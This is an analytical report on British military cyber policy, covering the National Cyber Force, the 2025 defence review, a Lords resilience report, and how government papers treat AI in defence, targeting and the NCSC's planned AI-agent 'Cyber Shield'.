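Joe Devanny, an academic who had submitted evidence to the reviewers, thought their proposals sensible but thin. In RUSI's *Cyber and the Strategic Defence Review*, he recalls urging them to learn from setting up and running the NCF, to make the military's cyber work more coherent, and to consider whether Britain's message about responsible cyber power had succeeded. They mostly took up the second point. Devanny accepts that a defence review had limited scope to deal with an organisation that defence does not fully own, but he says the review "leaves open the question of how best to use the NCF".

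Devanny expected the next national cyber strategy, now the delayed National Cyber Action Plan, to deal with that. He was also surprised that the reviewers left out "hunt forward" operations, the American term for sending defensive teams to search allies' networks. The military has since gone further on these operations than the review did.

Tollast worries about staffing. The army promised in 2021 to double its electronic warfare capability, and British doctrine had stressed combining cyber and electromagnetic work since 2018, but he sees little result in equipment or training. The new cyber training pipeline at Shrivenham had places for 32 specialists in 2025, whereas the army had re-formed just one unit, 13 Signal Regiment, around a core of roughly 250. The army was not due to recruit through the pipeline until early 2026, and Tollast fears that the army could lose some of its existing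 specialists to the new command.

Pay is part of the problem. The military's direct entry scheme offers £40,000 plus £25,000 in skills pay. That is more than the £51,000 average that Tollast cites for a cyber security specialist in London, but well below the £87,500 typically advertised there for an AI engineer. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command took on 26 of the scheme's graduates in late 2025 and put them to work securing networks at Corsham. That is a small number for an organisation with more than 700 staff.

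In the chapter "From Compliance to Combat", Swinney argues that culture is a bigger obstacle than technology. She thinks Britain will gain a military advantage only if its cyber and electromagnetic staff develop a "warfighting culture". These staff are trained for very different jobs. An electronic warfare operator on a ship may have only seconds to deal with an incoming missile, while a soldier who jams radios has to think about terrain and battery power. Someone who defends an aircraft's computers has to know which changes might make it unsafe to fly. Offensive cyber operations tend to be more complex and to matter most at the level of a whole campaign. Swinney sees the NCF as the clearest example of the cultural problem because it has its roots in intelligence and works under legal and political constraints.

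The United States can avoid some of the resulting choices because it has so many cyber operators. Swinney notes that its defence department had about 61,000, of whom 14,542 were aligned to the central Cyber Command and the rest served the individual services. Britain has too few specialists to staff both levels as fully. Each one the centre takes leaves one fewer on a ship or with a brigade, which is close to Tollast's complaint.

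Swinney has identified a real tension in the reviewers' design, although cultural explanations are hard to test from outside and can be applied to almost any disappointing reform. The reviewers wanted civilians and reservists to fill most of the command's posts because more of the expertise lies in civilian life. That is a reasonable answer to the skills shortage, but it makes a warfighting culture harder to build. Tollast gives the example of US Marines setting up battlefield networks, who have struggled for hours to coordinate with contractors working shifts at distant hubs.

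After the first year, the hunt teams exist and deploy regularly, which answers some of the doubts about defence. There is still no public evidence on whether the military gets what it needs from the NCF more quickly or more often than before.

### The House of Lords warning

On 16 November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?*, a much broader criticism of Britain's readiness that covers emergencies of every kind, from floods to war. The committee concluded that the government "appears complacent" and the country is "underprepared". It also wrote that Britain's defence "hardly looks resilient", citing the Strategic Defence Review and the later controversy over how to pay for the review's plans.

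The committee reported more than 90,000 attempted cyberattacks on the defence system a year. Healey had given almost the same figure as a two-year total. The annual number may have doubled, or the committee may have mistaken a two-year total for an annual one. Such totals also depend heavily on what counts as an attack, so they are a poor measure of whether the new command is working.

Most of the committee's proposals concern civilian life, including a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience and a legal requirement for companies and public bodies to run stress tests. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the committee also found the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill too limited in scope. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans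 were inadequate given the severity of the cyber threat. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the report carefully and was already working with local, regional and national bodies to strengthen resilience.

This matters to the NCF and the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force because the armed forces depend on civilian power, transport and communications, which an enemy could attack without touching a military network. It does not show how well either force performs, because neither is responsible for protecting supermarkets or hospitals.

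The committee also wants ministers to "stop being squeamish" about telling the public what threats it faces. It had finished its text by 29 October, before the November interviews in which Fayers described the hunt forces and General Sir Rob Magowan confirmed that Britain was conducting offensive operations. The two generals were unusually open about Britain's operations against its adversaries, which is a different subject from the threats the committee wanted ministers to discuss.

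## What the documents say about AI in defence and in cyber operations

Adversaries can use artificial intelligence (AI) in cyber attacks on Britain, defenders can use it to protect British networks, and the National Cyber Force (NCF) could use it in its own offensive operations. In the five papers, the government wrote a good deal about adversaries' use of AI, less about using it to defend networks, and almost nothing about using it in offensive cyber operations.

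### The papers of 2021 to 2023

In the Integrated Review of March 2021, the government treated AI mainly as a source of national strength, central to making Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. The National Cyber Strategy 2022 linked AI more closely to cyber operations. It listed AI among the technologies most important to cyber power, because AI systems need protecting and because AI can help with defensive work such as monitoring networks. The 2023 Refresh named AI as one of five priority technologies, alongside quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and future telecommunications. None of these statements about AI concerns the NCF's operations.

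### The Defence AI Strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is the only one of the five papers devoted to AI. In it the ministry set itself four objectives:

- become an "AI ready" organisation, by training leaders and staff, putting its data in order and building secure cloud computing
- adopt AI "at pace and scale", using mature tools at once while paying for research into more advanced ones
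- strengthen the British AI companies and universities that work on defence and security, for example by giving them access to military data and specialist computers
- shape the development of AI around the world to promote security, stability and democratic values

The ministry already had more than 200 research programmes involving AI. Its worked examples include software that finds objects in satellite images, boats that hunt for mines and a trial in Estonia in which soldiers used machine learning to plan faster. None of the examples is an offensive cyber operation.

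The ministry warned that adversaries might use AI to find and exploit weaknesses at a speed and scale that human-monitored systems could not defend against. It said AI could also intensify disinformation through fake accounts and fabricated video, and that adversaries might tamper with the data or hardware behind British AI so that people stopped trusting it. Citing open-source analysis, it named cyber as one of Russia's priorities for military AI research.

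The ministry wrote less about defending networks with AI. In his foreword, Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, imagined a military network that uses AI "to identify and defend against cyber threats", and the ministry listed more secure and resilient networks among the benefits of AI.

The ministry came closest to describing offensive use when it promised to develop "counter-AI techniques", with doctrine to govern them, to deny adversaries the benefits of their own AI. Interfering with the data behind an enemy's AI would meet the government's definition of an offensive cyber operation, and making a commander doubt the AI's output would fit the NCF's doctrine of cognitive effect. But the link between counter-AI techniques and the NCF's work is an inference, and some ways of defeating AI, such as decoys, don't require a cyber operation.

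### Human-machine teaming and the "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" policy

The UK Ministry of Defence made "human-machine teaming" its default way of adopting AI. In these teams, software quickly analyses large amounts of data, while people handle incomplete or changing information, make value judgments and remain accountable. The ministry gave ethical and legal reasons for this approach and expected such teams to perform better.

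A default allows exceptions, and the ministry wrote that the right degree of human control depends on the system, the mission and the circumstances. It also wanted to respond to some threats at "machine speed", which would leave people little time to judge each response. It was much firmer on nuclear weapons, promising that it would maintain human political control of them at all times. It made no equivalent promise about cyber operations, although the NCF's operations already need legal authorisation and ministerial approval.

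The UK Ministry of Defence's accompanying policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), commits the ministry to clear responsibilities, its existing safety rules, national and international law, and a process for adopting AI ethically. Its five ethical principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. "Understanding" means the people who work with a system know enough about how it behaves. The ministry presents the policy as a way to adopt AI faster, on the grounds that staff and companies will be more confident if they know the rules. Charl van der Walt and his co-authors make a similar case for the NCF's principles.

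Outside scrutiny of the policy is fairly weak. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, helped the UK Ministry of Defence to develop the principles and set up an ethics panel. The panel can challenge the ministry's approach, but CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes it as "advisory only", with no formal power to make decisions, so it cannot stop a project. It had met ten times by the time of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on responsible AI that credits the panel with an important part in writing the principles.

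### The planned joint warfare centre

The UK Ministry of Defence mentioned the NCF only once in the body of the strategy, in section 3.3.1 on keeping a military advantage in AI. The ministry promised a "joint warfare centre" to work on problems such as protecting its AI from attack, recognising AI-enabled deception and countering enemy AI. The centre would begin as a virtual network built around the new Defence AI Centre and the armed forces' Joint Force Cyber Group. Scientists, intelligence staff and the services' own warfare centres would contribute. The network would be "allied with" the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the NCF.

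"Allied with" could mean anything from sharing staff to attending an occasional meeting. The ministry gave the NCF no task, and most of the centre's problems were defensive. Countering enemy AI had the clearest offensive side, and the NCF's experience would be useful there.

There is little sign that the centre became an important body. In a June 2026 letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence announced a new AI taskforce and many other actions, but did not mention a joint warfare centre. The ministry may have dropped the idea or renamed it. An informal network could also exist without publicity.

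### AI in the 2025 review

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), the three outside reviewers treated AI as more urgent, calling greater use of AI and autonomy "an immediate priority" for Britain's conventional forces. Citing Ukraine, they argued that this would make weapons more accurate, more lethal and cheaper. They also recommended a protected Defence AI Investment Fund, whose money the ministry could not easily divert elsewhere.

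They expected AI, quantum technology and dependence on satellite communications to change cyber threats more than anything else, but thought AI could also make digital networks more resilient. They wanted the ministry to retire old computer systems, which exposed it to "intolerable" cyber risk regardless of AI.

The reviewers also discussed artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI that can, unaided, understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of situations as well as people can, or better. They wrote that forecasts of its arrival were "uncertain but shortening, with profound implications for Defence". Elsewhere they presented better data and digital systems as preparation for it. They did not explain how artificial general intelligence would affect cyber operations.

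SecurityWeek summarised the review as calling for more AI in both "defensive and offensive posture". That is a reasonable summary for the armed forces as a whole, since the reviewers wanted AI in weapons as well as in networks, but it does not describe a plan for the NCF. The reviewers discussed offensive cyber operations mainly in section 7.6, on cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, and neither its text nor its footnotes mention AI.

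### The digital targeting web

AI and offensive cyber operations are most closely connected in the digital targeting web, a planned network linking "sensors" that find a target, "deciders" who choose how to respond and "effectors" that act. When the UK Ministry of Defence announced the web in May 2025, it listed aircraft, drones and offensive cyber operations as possible ways to disable a target.

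In a simple case, a satellite and a drone both detect an enemy command post. The network combines their reports, and AI helps staff to identify the post and compare ways to deal with it. A missile could destroy it within minutes. A cyber operation might silence it without killing anyone, or make it work so badly that the enemy staff lose confidence in their orders. If the commander chooses the cyber operation, AI will have informed that decision but need not be used to carry it out.

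Cyber operations are harder to fit into a fast network than missiles. An aircraft can attack a target discovered within the past hour, but a cyber operation could be a quick option only if the NCF had already prepared it and ministers had already approved it, or at least its general type. The reviewers wanted the web to give commanders "choice and speed", but for cyber operations it may add more choice than speed.

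### Progress in 2026

The reviewers set 2027 as the date for the web. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reports that the army used the web in a May 2026 exercise with hundreds of soldiers, as part of Project Asgard, the army's programme for finding and striking targets faster. So part of the system already works, at least in exercises.

*The Defence Investment Plan*, published by the UK Ministry of Defence on 30 June 2026, allocated £1.8 billion to the web over four years, and another £5.5 billion to the "digital backbone" of networks and computing that supports it. A first usable version of a cloud service for secret data, which the ministry calls the foundation of the web, was due later in 2026. The ministry expects the web to reach full operating capability only between 2030 and 2035, so whatever it delivers in 2027 will be an early version.

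Progress on the Defence AI Investment Fund is harder to judge. The UK Ministry of Defence mentioned a protected AI fund in the plan but gave it no budget. It did give figures for four AI programmes over four years:

| Programme | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Getting AI to front-line forces quickly |
| Project FRONTIER and related work | £100 million | Using the most advanced AI to support decisions |
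| Land AI C2 | £80 million | Helping army commanders to decide faster |
| AI for underwater dominance | £20 million | Analysing data from underwater surveillance |

These total £300 million, though the ministry will also spend on AI within larger programmes such as the targeting web. The £300 million may be the fund under another name, part of the fund, or separate from it.

Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) has four tasks: combining intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning and running swarms of drones. Offensive cyber operations are not among them, but some of the work might help the NCF, which also has to make sense of large amounts of intelligence.

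Under the plan, the ministry also intends to strengthen its cyber defences with AI and quantum technologies between 2030 and 2035, which seems late given how quickly AI-assisted attacks are improving. The trade body techUK also lists £115 million for protecting Britain against AI-related threats, including risks from autonomous AI agents. The ministry left some highly sensitive capabilities out of the plan, so the lack of an AI budget for offensive cyber operations is weak evidence that no such budget exists.

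### Do the ministry's AI rules bind the NCF?

The Ministry of Defence's AI rules clearly apply to its own work, but it is less clear how far they apply to the National Cyber Force, which it shares with the intelligence agencies.

There is a good argument that the UK Ministry of Defence's AI rules cover at least some of the NCF's work. In its 2022 strategy, the ministry wrote that its approach applies "however and wherever in Defence AI is used". Military personnel serve in the NCF, and if the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory builds an AI tool for the force, the rules would presumably cover that work.

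In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence issued more detailed rules in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is part of the ministry's internal rulebook. This one requires the ministry to follow national and international law and the five ethical principles when it develops or uses AI. It also covers safety, security and the checks that show a system is fit for use.

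The argument is much weaker for the intelligence agencies' side of the force. GCHQ and MI6 are not part of the ministry, so the ministry's rulebook does not on its own bind them. All NCF operations must also fall within GCHQ's legal functions. If a GCHQ officer used a GCHQ-built AI tool in an NCF operation, that would not obviously count as the ministry's use of AI.

In its 2022 strategy, the ministry listed the NCF with the NCSC as an ally of the joint warfare centre, not with the military bodies that would form the centre. This suggests that officials saw the force as a partner of defence rather than simply a part of it, though the wording of a list cannot settle the question of authority. The ministry also acknowledged that AI raised questions about intelligence law and permission to share information. It planned an "Operational AI" task force to deal with policy problems affecting military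 operations and "key intelligence activities".

The ministry's rules appear to bind its own people and equipment inside the NCF, but not automatically those of the agencies. The force may have adopted a common internal standard, which would be the sensible way to run mixed teams. Either way, the laws on warrants and armed conflict apply to an operation whether or not it uses AI. The uncertainty is about details such as how much testing a tool needs and who has to understand it before staff can use it.

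The UK Ministry of Defence could clear this up by including a sentence on joint forces in its AI framework or policies. In the June 2026 letter, its leaders promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, and the investment plan promises new policies on dependable AI and its responsible use.

### The NCF's own use of AI

In the five papers, the government does not describe any NCF operation that used AI. On its *Leading on cyber* page, Cyber and Specialist Operations Command describes its efforts to get AI out of laboratories and into users' hands, but it covers the NCF under a separate heading. The NCF has access to GCHQ's expertise, so it probably uses AI in some way, for instance to sort data or translate messages. But that is a guess, and it is no basis for judging whether AI chooses targets or acts inside their networks.

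The most relevant public comment from inside the force is a chapter on the 2030s in the RUSI collection of July 2026, written by an NCF official identified only as DW. According to the collection's editors, MacColl and colleagues, DW thinks the principles of 2023 are still valuable but must evolve, or they could become irrelevant or too restrictive by the next decade.

DW describes three scenarios for 2035. In the first, people and computers are more closely integrated. In the second, AI runs much of life in "smart cities". In the third, companies lead the governance of technology. DW concludes that Britain should reconsider its commitment to some of the force's operating principles.

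Such worlds could make it harder to keep operations accountable, precise and calibrated. If one AI system managed a city's traffic, power and hospitals, an operation against a single user of that system could affect everyone else. If companies controlled the technology, a government might struggle to act without their knowledge or consent. But these problems are at least as much a reason to find better ways of applying the principles as to relax them, because an operation that could spread through a whole city needs more precision than one against a single server.

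DW's chapter, which is not official policy, shows that at least one person in the NCF expects AI to change the conditions in which the force works. It also shows that the force was willing to let that person argue publicly for changing its principles.

### The "Cyber Shield"

The government has been much more explicit about AI in national cyber defence. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC set out plans for a "Cyber Shield" made up of AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) describes "red" agents that would look for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended against attacks in real time. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would exchange information securely with the others. The system would also scan important British networks for exposed weaknesses and automatically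 block known malicious websites across the country.

The NCSC justified the project by citing the threat from adversaries' use of AI. It wrote that AI already helps attackers find weaknesses and study their targets, so work that once took weeks can take minutes. It also expects that attackers will soon be able to automate an entire intrusion. The Ministry of Defence had described faster AI-enabled attacks as a possibility in 2022, and by 2026 the NCSC was describing them as already happening.

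The shield is still a plan, and the NCSC accepts that it "faces significant delivery challenges". The NCSC needs help from leading AI companies and the operators of essential services, and intends to start with small trials. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told Muncaster that the hardest part would be getting government and industry to share intelligence in a way they trust and can act on.

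The NCSC has to discuss its plans openly because it needs other organisations to join in, whereas the NCF benefits from secrecy. The two also face different risks from letting AI act alone. A defensive agent's mistake could knock a British service offline, but the owner has agreed to the agent's presence and can switch it off. An offensive agent would be working in a system whose owner has not agreed, and its mistakes could harm bystanders or provoke a hostile state before anyone in Britain noticed. Software that finds weaknesses for defenders to repair could also help an attacker, so the NCF would have an obvious interest in the red agents, although the NCSC's plan, as Muncaster reports it, gives the force no role.
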